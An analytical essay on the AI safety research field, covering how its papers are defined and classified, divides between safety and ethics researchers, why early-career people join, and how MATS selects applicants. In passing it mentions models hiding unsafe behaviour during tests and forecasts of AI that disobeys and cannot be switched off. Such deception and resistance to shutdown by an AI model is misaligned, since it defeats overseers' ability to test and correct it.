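*AI Safety for Everyone* raises a friendlier objection. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude researchers who want to make AI safe for other reasons. The public may also conclude that the subject is only about the end of the world. And people who find predictions of existential catastrophe implausible may come to resist safety measures in general, including ones they would otherwise support.

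Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose treating AI safety as a continuation of engineers' long-standing safety work in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. They find many parallels in their review of 383 papers. Keeping a learning robot within fixed limits while it explores uses ideas from control theory. Making a classifier cope with corrupted images is close to reliability engineering, and defending against deliberately misleading inputs resembles cybersecurity. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not want to diminish the study of existential risk.

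The review shows that such work exists and that its authors call it safety. It cannot show that the narrow definition has driven anyone away, because a review of papers misses people who left the field or never joined it. The third drawback is plausible but also untested.

One reply is that the parallel with older engineering fails on the specialists' main concern. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants alignment researchers to adopt the habits of aviation and nuclear safety, but points out that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, a problem that safety engineers have largely not had to face. If funders judged all of this work as one subject, research on cooperative models could easily crowd out research on deceptive ones, because it is easier to do and to publish. That is a reason to keep a separate name for the harder problem,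 but a weaker reason to reserve the word "safety" for it.

### Whose harm counts?

Silva and Oduro tried to measure what the narrow definition leaves out. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They reasoned that if AI safety has inherited this habit, its researchers will treat harm to Black people as "bias" and reserve the word "catastrophe" for dangers that also threaten the well-off. They derived three expectations from this idea and said what results would count against each.

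Researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. A language model then sorted the papers in two stages.

1. It put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. When unsure, it kept a paper as ethics or safety, which left 8,374.
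2. A related model read these again with longer instructions. It removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note and recorded the methods, the evidence and any mention of race or of harm to people.

This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm that AI does to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
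| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyses a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Uses data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draws on a deployed system | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Eight of the safety papers mention race, six of them only in passing, for example as a label in a dataset. None makes it the central topic. No safety abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both classes, 254 papers deal substantially with race, and only 3 of them use the vocabulary of safety to describe the racial harm.

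A good part of the gap in the first row comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on harm that AI does to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts should be expected to mention such harm. For safety papers, catastrophic risk alone does not count as harm to people, so a paper about stopping a chatbot from helping someone release a deadly virus could be counted as not mentioning harm. Under a very wide definition of safety that merged the two classes, 55 per cent of the papers would mention harm to people.

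The result on race has a similar problem. The instructions assign papers on social bias in language models to the ethics class unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Silva and Oduro concede that their finding that race research belongs to ethics is therefore "partly true by construction". They rely instead on three measures they consider independent of the classes: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary the race papers use and where those papers appear.

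Only the last measure, publication venue, is fully independent of how the papers were classified. How often safety papers mention race depends on which papers count as safety. The vocabulary measure is better because it covers race papers in both classes, but the model that judged the vocabulary had already been told each paper's class, which may have biased its judgement. The four machine-learning conferences published 76 per cent of all the papers but only 30 of the 254 on race, while the three ethics conferences published 2.5 per cent of all papers and 139 of those on race. This is good evidence that research on race mostly appears outside the venues that publish most safety research. It is weaker evidence about safety in particular, because those venues publish little research on race of any kind.

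Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on where a team draws the border between classes. Silva and Oduro compared their classes with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers. They agreed with 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 per cent of their safety labels. They put most of the other papers labelled safety in the reliability or general classes, because Roytburg and Miller had counted work on robustness as safety.

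Some of the findings are hard to explain by definitions. One group of 91 safety papers evaluates harmful and untrustworthy output, and its description includes biased and unfair output, yet none of the 91 treats race as a substantial topic. More troubling, several papers found that tools for making models safer, such as filters for toxic language and alignment training, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English, but these papers were published as ethics research. An engineer who builds such a filter would want to know that it fails for a whole group of users, but she may never see the paper because safety and ethics research are divided.

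Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. Their data fit this claim, but could also simply reflect that most safety papers hardly discuss people of any kind. Only 2 per cent of abstracts on interpretability, the largest subject, mention harm to people, compared with 46 per cent of those on auditing. Papers on catastrophe are also scarce, with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounting for 28 of the 2,182 papers. Even in ethics research, under 2 per cent of abstracts name Black communities.

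The study covers only titles and abstracts, so a paper that reports results by race only in its main text would not count. The model also missed some abstracts that refer to Black people indirectly, such as "dark-skinned patients". A second model gave the same label in most cases, including almost all of those about race. Where the labels differed, one of the authors chose between them and kept the original in 96 of 131 cases.

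Evidence from people is also scarce for practical reasons. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects. Respondents across disciplines thought such research valuable, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. The sample probably understates the problem, because Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together.

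### Two groups of authors

A safety researcher could answer Silva and Oduro that ethics researchers study discrimination, so others need not. That answer works only if results reach one group from the other, and Roytburg and Miller looked at whether researchers in the two groups work together. They took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and linked authors who had written together. They counted an author as pure safety or pure ethics if all the keywords in that author's papers came from one list, and as mixed otherwise.

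They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one group, safety or ethics, compared with about half if the pure authors had paired up at random. Researchers in different groups are also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Five steps or fewer link 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, but would link 21.5 per cent if the group labels were shuffled among the same authors.

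The 83 per cent figure seems to describe only the half of the field that had already kept to one side. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors, and the three numbers fit together exactly if one counts only ties between pure authors. Mixed authors, however, make up 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network. A single keyword can make an author mixed, though, so many mixed authors may never have worked seriously on both subjects.

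Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the groups is fragile because it runs through a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But the figure would still be 52.9 per cent if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of it is explained by a few people in any such network having a great many co-authors. The division between the groups is real, but it looks less severe than the paper's abstract suggests.

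### Joining the groups, or raising the standard of evidence

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share tests, venues and methods. A shared test might require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups equally, so that a developer could not improve one result by quietly worsening the other. Conferences could use mixed panels of reviewers and ask for co-authors from both the technical and social sciences. Interpretability tools could help auditors find out why a system discriminates. Ethics researchers have ways of involving affected people, which would help with the question of whose values a model should follow, which alignment researchers often leave vague.

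The shared test would catch a toxicity filter that penalises a dialect, a problem both groups care about. In other cases the two groups may want different things, which is why Jha and colleagues favour separate submission tracks. Mixed panels could also make matters worse if each half rejected work it did not recognise as serious.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more modestly look for shared problems rather than a shared community. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that both literatures deal with opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and poor records of training data. Researchers in the two fields approach these problems differently. For instance, ethics researchers ask whether a rejected applicant can act on the explanation she is given, while safety researchers ask whether an explanation helps them monitor and control the model. Over the years,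 the wording of safety abstracts has become more like that of ethics abstracts. The subjects may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

Navaie's proposal is about the quality of evidence. Most machine-learning papers show that a system can do something, for which a good average score is enough. A safety claim is that a system will not do something, even when a user or the model itself is working against the test. A model that behaves well 99.9 per cent of the time may still be unacceptable, depending on what happens in the remaining cases.

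He therefore proposes eight principles, each of which a reviewer can score from 0 to 2 using the paper and its published materials. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release code and data unless these were hazardous, and report failures as well as successes. They would keep a running list of what they do not know. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result.

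In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of such habits. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was very small, and he coded it alone while arguing for the reform that the result supports. He calculated that the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. He plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

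Independent replication would answer much of the complaint about insularity, but it is slow, and researchers choose forums over journals to avoid delay. The first researchers to adopt it would also be at a disadvantage, because rivals could publish while they waited for another team to replicate their results. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that conferences, funders and laboratories would have to solve together. In AI safety, a single funder could solve much of the problem by paying for replications and requiring them for large grants, but the replicating team would then depend on the same donor as the team it was checking.

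## Why does AI safety attract people early in their careers?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of newcomers about why they chose AI safety, so every explanation rests on indirect evidence. The two best-supported explanations are that student groups and free courses recruit heavily at universities, and that the field is new enough for beginners to do useful work. Fear of what AI may soon do also motivates many people. It ought to motivate forty-year-olds too, but it draws in more young people, mainly because they have less to give up.

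### How young is the field?

In 2024 AE Studio, an organisation that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did other work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. Nearly nine in ten of the alignment researchers were men.

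AE Studio found almost all of its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it probably missed many senior people at universities and companies who never read either site. But it recruited both groups this way and only one turned out to be young, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers weren't all beginners either, since 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

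The MATS fellowship publishes its applicants' education but not their ages, and someone with only a bachelor's degree may be 22 or 45. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44 per cent in the sixth cohort to 35 per cent in the ninth, while the share at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent. MATS nevertheless concludes that its applicants are becoming less formally qualified. Only the tenth cohort's figures give that conclusion any support, with 8 per cent at doctoral level, but the percentages for that cohort add up to just 75.

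Growth alone makes a field look young. If the number of staff grows by 20 to 25 per cent a year, as it probably has at the technical safety organisations, then 42 to 49 per cent of them joined in the past three years, even if nobody ever leaves. AI as a whole is also drawing more young people. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024. These trends don't explain why some of these people prefer safety to other work on AI, or why more people in mid-career don't join them.

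### The case for dropping everything

The most urgent version of the recruiting argument comes from the career adviser 80,000 Hours. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts its podcast, made it late in 2026 in *It's still up to us in 2027*. Her argument has six steps:

1. Frontier companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, which could speed up progress dramatically as soon as 2027.
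2. Within 12 to 18 months, the companies could then have models that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want and can't be switched off.
3. For almost everyone except top executives at those companies, 2027 may therefore be the last year in which their work can affect the outcome.
4. Such work can succeed. California now makes the largest AI companies report how they manage severe risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators in.
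5. Safety organisations lack suitable staff, and funders have money waiting for good projects.
6. People who leave other important work can go back to it later if the world gets through this period.

She concludes that listeners who could work on AI safety should make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

The argument depends mostly on the forecast in its first two steps, which some well-informed people share. Paul Christiano expects much faster gains in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research in the way it has already automated mathematics, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Rodriguez also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away and now thinks AI may match the best human researchers within months.

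Other specialists expect slower progress. When AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, they generally did not expect human-level AI within five years, although they wrongly believed that their colleagues did. That survey is old, and the models have improved a great deal since. But even someone who expects human-level AI soon can doubt that it will lead to catastrophe, which would also require the models to disobey and everyone to fail at stopping them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That estimate is alarming, but it covers a whole decade and does not imply that 2027 will be the decisive year.

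The forecast also affects how much a delay matters. Rodriguez borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. If only a year remains and changing career takes three months, waiting one month wastes 11 per cent of the nine useful months left. If ten years remain, it wastes less than 1 per cent of the useful time. On the longer forecast, a listener may still have good reason to enter the field, but not to do so immediately.

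80,000 Hours exists partly to make such arguments, and reports that it has helped more than 1,000 people move towards work on the risks of AI. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends. She also acknowledges that, in her colleagues' experience, many people drop out once they see how much work the change involves.

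She also speaks mostly to people who already have careers. Her examples include Anca Florescu, who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company, and Calum Best, whose decision to leave global health felt so big that it took two years. If the argument alone determined who joined, we would expect the field to include many people like them.

Young people can move into AI safety with less to lose. A second-year student has not yet built a reputation in another subject, and few people depend on her income, though she may have to give up her degree. *Strah od 'superinteligentne' AI tjera studente Harvarda i MIT-a da napuste faks*, an article on the Croatian news site 24sata, retells a Forbes story about students who left Harvard and MIT because they thought AI was moving too fast for them to wait. Some went to work on safety. Others feared that automation would overtake them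 before they found a job, or wanted to join an "AI gold rush". 24sata gives no numbers, so the article shows that such students exist but not how common they are.

Younger researchers may also find the danger easier to believe in. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* used a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which those with five years of experience or less rated the risks of human-level AI higher than their seniors did. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, noticed the same difference when he talked to more than 100 academics. Survey respondents who had thought more about human-level AI were also more concerned. The analysis looks at one characteristic at a time, so it can't show whether youth itself matters or whether younger researchers had met the arguments more often.

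### Room for beginners

A newcomer to AI safety can catch up with existing research sooner than in an older science, where this may take years. The best-known list of AI safety problems dates from 2016, and most of the field's conference papers were published in 2024 or later. Few people with decades of experience are competing for its senior posts, too.

Some people have advanced very fast as a result. Neel Nanda led a safety team at Google DeepMind at 26. Wiblin and Rodriguez introduce him on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* as the author of dozens of influential papers and a mentor to 50 less experienced researchers, seven of whom have gone on to work at large AI companies. Hobbhahn went from his doctorate to running Apollo Research within a few years.

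Research from training programmes is better evidence than individual careers. MATS, which trains newcomers, led more of the safety papers in the conference count than any other listed organisation. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide to the company's fellowship, reports that fellows worked on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a behavioural trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait. But fellows are not always students, and they work with experienced mentors who may have supplied the idea.

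Nanda says his success is "mostly luck". People hear about him because he succeeded, and podcasts rarely cover beginners whose projects led nowhere. Rodriguez also warns that organisations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work. She says she can barely keep up with the field herself, although following it is her full-time job.

If beginners come mainly because the field is new, it should attract them less as the amount to read grows. The MATS figures are mixed evidence for this. Multiplying the percentages by the number of applicants gives about 520 applicants with only a bachelor's degree in the sixth cohort, 450 in the ninth and 770 in the tenth, while the field became more crowded throughout. The tenth-cohort figure is uncertain because of gaps in that cohort's data, and other things also changed in those years, including the amount of recruiting.

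### Recruiters on campus

Many newcomers learn about AI safety through a student group. A typical group runs an introductory reading course, identifies keen members and helps them apply for fellowships. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that starts new groups, claims that talented students quite often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. It counts groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities.

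The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025-2026* reports that more than 15 of the group's members found AI safety roles that year, which it calls an outlier. It advises other groups to look for promising people in their introductory courses and to spend a lot of organisers' time on them, especially in one-to-one conversations. One of the group's directors was a second-year student, according to Georgia Tech, so the person recruiting a newcomer may be no older than the newcomer.

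A year earlier, the same group ran an AI safety track at the university's main AI hackathon, with support from Anthropic and Apart Research. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that about half of those who submitted a project later joined the introductory course or became active members. These students had chosen that track and finished a project, so they were probably already more interested than most.

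Donors pay for much of the support for people entering the field. Open Philanthropy funded most university AI safety groups before it passed that job to Kairos, which also funds the Seeding Initiative. Free online courses reach people without a group nearby. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge, and more than 10,000 people have since taken its courses, some of which cover biosecurity instead of AI. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

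It is unclear how many of these students would have found the field anyway. The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. But the survey covered only people already doing such work, so it left out students who attended a group and then chose other careers. It can't show what the respondents would have done without a group. Groups also tend to start where a few students already care about the field, so universities with a group would probably send more people into it than others even if the groups had no effect.

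The Seeding Initiative could test how much having a group at a university increases the number of students who enter AI safety. It has published a list of 36 universities and colleges where it wants to start a group. If it chose half of them at random to go first, the difference between the two halves in how many students later entered the field would be a fair estimate of a group's effect.

Some AI safety programmes seek out older professionals, which suggests that recruiters aren't choosing young people because they are easier to persuade. Anthropic designed its fellowship mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, though it invited applicants at any stage. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several programmes for people changing careers, including one for senior security professionals. Most programmes on the map don't require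 a PhD, so a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old engineer can both apply. But organisers can reach students more easily, with a stall and some pizza, because thousands of them live on one campus, have some free evenings and must choose a career soon anyway.

### Pay and reputation

AI safety used to offer very little money, but that has changed. According to the unofficial guide, Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, a rate of about $200,000 a year, which is far more than a doctoral student earns. Over 40 per cent of the first group of fellows later joined the company full-time, according to the same guide.

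Pay like this can explain why a student prefers a safety fellowship to a doctorate, but it does much less to explain why she prefers safety to other work on AI, because the same companies also hire people to make their models more capable. The field also attracted students when it had almost no paid jobs. David Krueger, for example, joined his research group in 2013 because he feared human extinction.

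Building a reputation may matter more to people who don't have one yet. In 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three together had more than twice as many mentions, and MATS summarises the results as connections and credentials coming ahead of skills. A recent graduate gains more from a well-known mentor's reference than a researcher with ten years of publications does, so this benefit should especially attract people early in their careers. However, the alumni were describing what they got out of MATS, which may differ from why they applied.

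### Does a bad job market push them?

AI may also push young people towards safety work by worsening their other job prospects. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 16 per cent relative to others between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated this work in August 2026 and put the gap at 19 per cent for people aged 22 to 25. In a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey of 3,801 American students, 47 per cent had thought about changing their major because of AI.

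*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. AI had produced several major proofs in the preceding months. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. Several said they feared spending months on a problem that a model might then solve at the first attempt.

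Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT warn against treating the responses as rigorous data. They spread the form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated solutions on 6 October, and that release may have changed many minds.

Mathematicians who leave the field don't necessarily enter AI safety. Brandenberger and colleagues printed a random half of the written comments from their survey, including 29 about careers and the job market. One of the 29 mentions AI safety, and that respondent would move only if they thought it possible to make a difference and "if I become sufficiently worried about existential AI risk." Elsewhere in the survey, three people wrote that the danger to humanity made worries about mathematics look small, but none said they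 planned to work on reducing it.

Young scientists can lose faith in academia for other reasons. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs in 2025, after the American government changed how it funds science. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The funding changes may also explain some of the mathematicians' pessimism.

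The timing also suggests that the job market is not a main cause. Most of AE Studio's alignment researchers were already under 30 in 2024, two years before the shock in mathematics. Poor prospects elsewhere could still have contributed to the recent rise in applications. MATS received 1,296 completed applications for its ninth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in the summer of 2026. But a graduate who only wants a job that won't be automated has little reason to choose AI safety, because companies are trying to automate that research too.

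### What surveys of motives miss

Asking newcomers why they became interested in AI safety would help compare these explanations, but the older surveys mostly covered what people needed or planned to do next. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, found that industry professionals wanted jobs, fellowships and something to show employers, while academics wanted reading lists and project ideas. Of 61 people who answered a survey about an introductory course, the great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding.

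Surveying the people admitted to AI safety programmes would give a misleading picture of why people apply, because programmes select partly for motivation. MATS accepts about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and says that the strongest show "clear mission alignment". Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants care mainly about the danger from AI and 700 mainly about their careers. If selectors take 10 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, they admit 30 and 21 people. In a survey of those 51, 59 per cent would give the danger as their main reason, compared with 30 per cent of all applicants.

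The error grows if successful applicants are more willing to reply to surveys afterwards. MATS says its voluntary alumni survey leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Application essays are no better as evidence, because applicants know what selectors hope to read. An anonymous questionnaire sent to every applicant before decisions are made, with a question about age, would avoid most of these problems, though it would still miss people who considered applying but didn't.

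### Why some stay away or leave

In interviews with close to 100 AI researchers around 2022, Vael Gates found that only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Not having heard of it must be a much rarer reason for not working on it now. Among those who discussed the subject, some felt unqualified to work on it, while others thought the problem would matter only in the distant future or did not believe in it at all. Better recruiting could help with people who feel unqualified, but the others disagree with the premises. Gates and Hobbhahn both found that explaining worked better than trying to convince people, so an appeal like Rodriguez's may put off some sceptics.

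People may also distrust effective altruism, the movement around the field. Of the roughly 125 alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, four called themselves conservative and few were women. Many students would therefore see hardly anyone like themselves there. Even among the effective altruists surveyed, only about a quarter agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus. The surveys reached people who were already involved, so the number of students this keeps away is unknown.

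The work can also be distressing. AE Studio's alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. The field may make people anxious, or anxious people may choose it. The researchers also generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment. Rejection adds to the strain. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that there are far more applicants than places, and Rodriguez says that applying for effective altruism jobs was among the lowest points of her twenties.

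Fear of AI's dangers brings people into safety jobs, but it can also lead them to leave. The most visible departures are from frontier companies. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, then quit the industry in September. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) covered his resignation and the growing alarm among other researchers. According to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026), Coxon had come to believe that even Anthropic could not responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believes the company is trying its best.

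Other researchers left for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote about how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions" but did not say exactly what had gone wrong. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts. In October, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal in Transformer, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. Those who follow his advice may stay in the field and work elsewhere.

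Less is known about beginners who leave quietly. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* presents a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, but lists as an open question how many still work in AI safety one, two or three years later. The answer would help explain why the field is young, because a field that keeps losing people and replacing them with graduates stays young even if it appeals equally to every age. About 60 per cent of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed had been involved for less than two years. Growth of 20 to 25 per cent a year would, on its own, make only about a third of the field that new. Many people may therefore be leaving early, or newcomers may be more willing to answer a survey on a forum.

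## How do newcomers get in, and how well are they selected?

Most newcomers learn AI safety research in short programmes, and the closer a programme is to a paid job, the harder it is to get into. MATS has the best-documented admissions. For summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers. Its records give little reason to think that applications can show which of the strong candidates will do best.

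### The usual route

The usual advice to technical researchers is to take a short course, learn to run experiments, join a part-time project and then apply for a full-time fellowship. The guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes these steps and gives rough acceptance rates, some of which are its author's own estimates.

| Step | Example | What it involves | Money | Share accepted |
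|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot's technical course | 6 days | Free | Probably high |
| Skills training | ARENA | 1 month of programming | Free | No figure |
| Part-time project | SPAR | About 3 months, online | Unpaid | About 20% |
| Full-time fellowship | MATS | 10 weeks in autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | 5.7% in summer 2026 |
| Company fellowship | Anthropic's | Full-time research | $3,850 a week | At most 1.6% in autumn 2025 |

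A BlueDot course gives an overview of the subject and some first contacts. Student and local groups run slower versions. One *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, for example, is for a course that meets weekly and ends with a project, which can be anything from a blog post to a workshop paper. ARENA teaches people to build and examine transformers, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. Many mentors assume applicants know this material, but anyone can work through it online without being admitted to the course.

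In a part-time project, a small team works under an experienced researcher, often alongside jobs or studies. The team aims for a first research result, ideally a paper at a leading conference, though according to the guide this may take several projects in a row. SPAR is the largest of these programmes and AI Safety Camp the oldest. The 20 per cent chance at SPAR is for someone who tries for three to five projects.

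Apart Research selects people through a three-day online hackathon. Between 5 and 20 per cent of entries lead to a studio of four to six weeks, and about 40 per cent of studio participants go on to a fellowship of four to six months. An entry therefore has roughly a 2 to 8 per cent chance of leading to the fellowship. Entrants who are not selected still have a small piece of research to include when they apply to other programmes.

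The full-time fellowships, which include MATS, Astra and the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, resemble temporary research jobs. OpenAI announced its programme in April 2026. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme in Berkeley and London and gave each fellow a stipend, housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing. Ten weeks is short for research, so some fellows stay longer. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, they can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding.

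The guide's author thinks, based on anecdotes, that the typical person accepted at this level already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or an equivalent achievement. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning if they can show strong reasoning and research potential.

Few fellows seem to have taken every step on the ladder. In a dataset of 647 alumni of nine late-stage fellowships, only 12.4 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand, and at MATS the figure was 15.1 per cent. These figures could be too low if some people left part-time projects off their public profiles. But most fellows probably came from universities or ordinary jobs and skipped at least one step.

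### Governance and doctoral routes

Governance has its own fellowships. GovAI's is for researchers, Talos prepares people for European policy work, and Horizon places fellows in Washington. Some people do more than one programme. In the same dataset, 13 alumni had done both GovAI and ERA, another research fellowship, the same number as had done both MATS and SPAR.

MATS also takes governance researchers. Of the 445 people who chose its policy and strategy track for summer 2026, 17 received an offer (3.8 per cent), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who chose the experimental research track (6.4 per cent). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 17 may have been admitted to a different one. MATS looks for policy professionals who write well and know how government works, preferably with a background in a subject like national security or US–China relations. That probably makes the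 policy track harder for students to get into than the technical one, because they can learn to run experiments at home but can't easily get experience working in government.

A doctorate is the slower, more traditional training. The guide suggests that a machine-learning researcher with several publications apply only to the most selective fellowships or straight to jobs. People also combine a doctorate with a job, as one researcher did by taking leave from a doctorate at Berkeley to work at Redwood Research. According to that researcher's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, getting into a doctoral programme is no more predictable than getting into a fellowship, since first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI programme are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application.

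### How MATS filters its applicants

According to MATS's director, the programme accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Among applicants who completed every stage in 2025, the rate was about 7 per cent. The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7 per cent, but MATS had changed its process by then, so it is unclear whether this was a rise from 4.3 per cent or a fall from 7 per cent.

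These 2026 figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. Its author had access to internal records and cites an internal memo, so they probably work at or with MATS. One part, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows the applicants through selection.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
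| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Considered further, for example in a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. The commentary beside the table says mentors ranked about 30 per cent of those they reviewed, but 189 out of 804 is 23.5 per cent.

Until then, applicants had sent a separate application to each mentor group they wanted to join. In 2026 a language model read every application first and rejected people who clearly fell short. It then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, the total was

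0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Half of the technical score came from machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics. The research score also depended on how closely the applicant's experience matched the projects on offer. Directly relevant experience counted in full, related experience was multiplied by 0.85 and distant experience by 0.60.

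Suppose a physicist applying to MATS scores 4 out of 4 for research, but in a distant subject. She gets 1 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Because her subject is distant, her research score drops to 2.4. Her technical score is 1.9, so her total is about 2.3, compared with an average of about 2.5 among people who reached mentor review. If her research had been directly relevant, she would have scored 3.1. MATS welcomes people from other sciences in its announcements, but its formula puts them at a considerable disadvantage.

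MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* explains that the staff chose the weights by judgement, without fitting them to data. Three side routes let some people below the bar reach the mentors. The mentors then chose whom they wanted. They could see the language model's advice on each applicant but didn't have to follow it.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports how often a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. For everyone who applied to do experimental research, the figure is 82 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a useless score. But this is partly because the score was used to screen applicants, so most people with low scores never reached the mentors and couldn't be ranked. Among those who did reach them, the figure is 68 per cent, so the score was of some use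 but often didn't match the mentors' choices.

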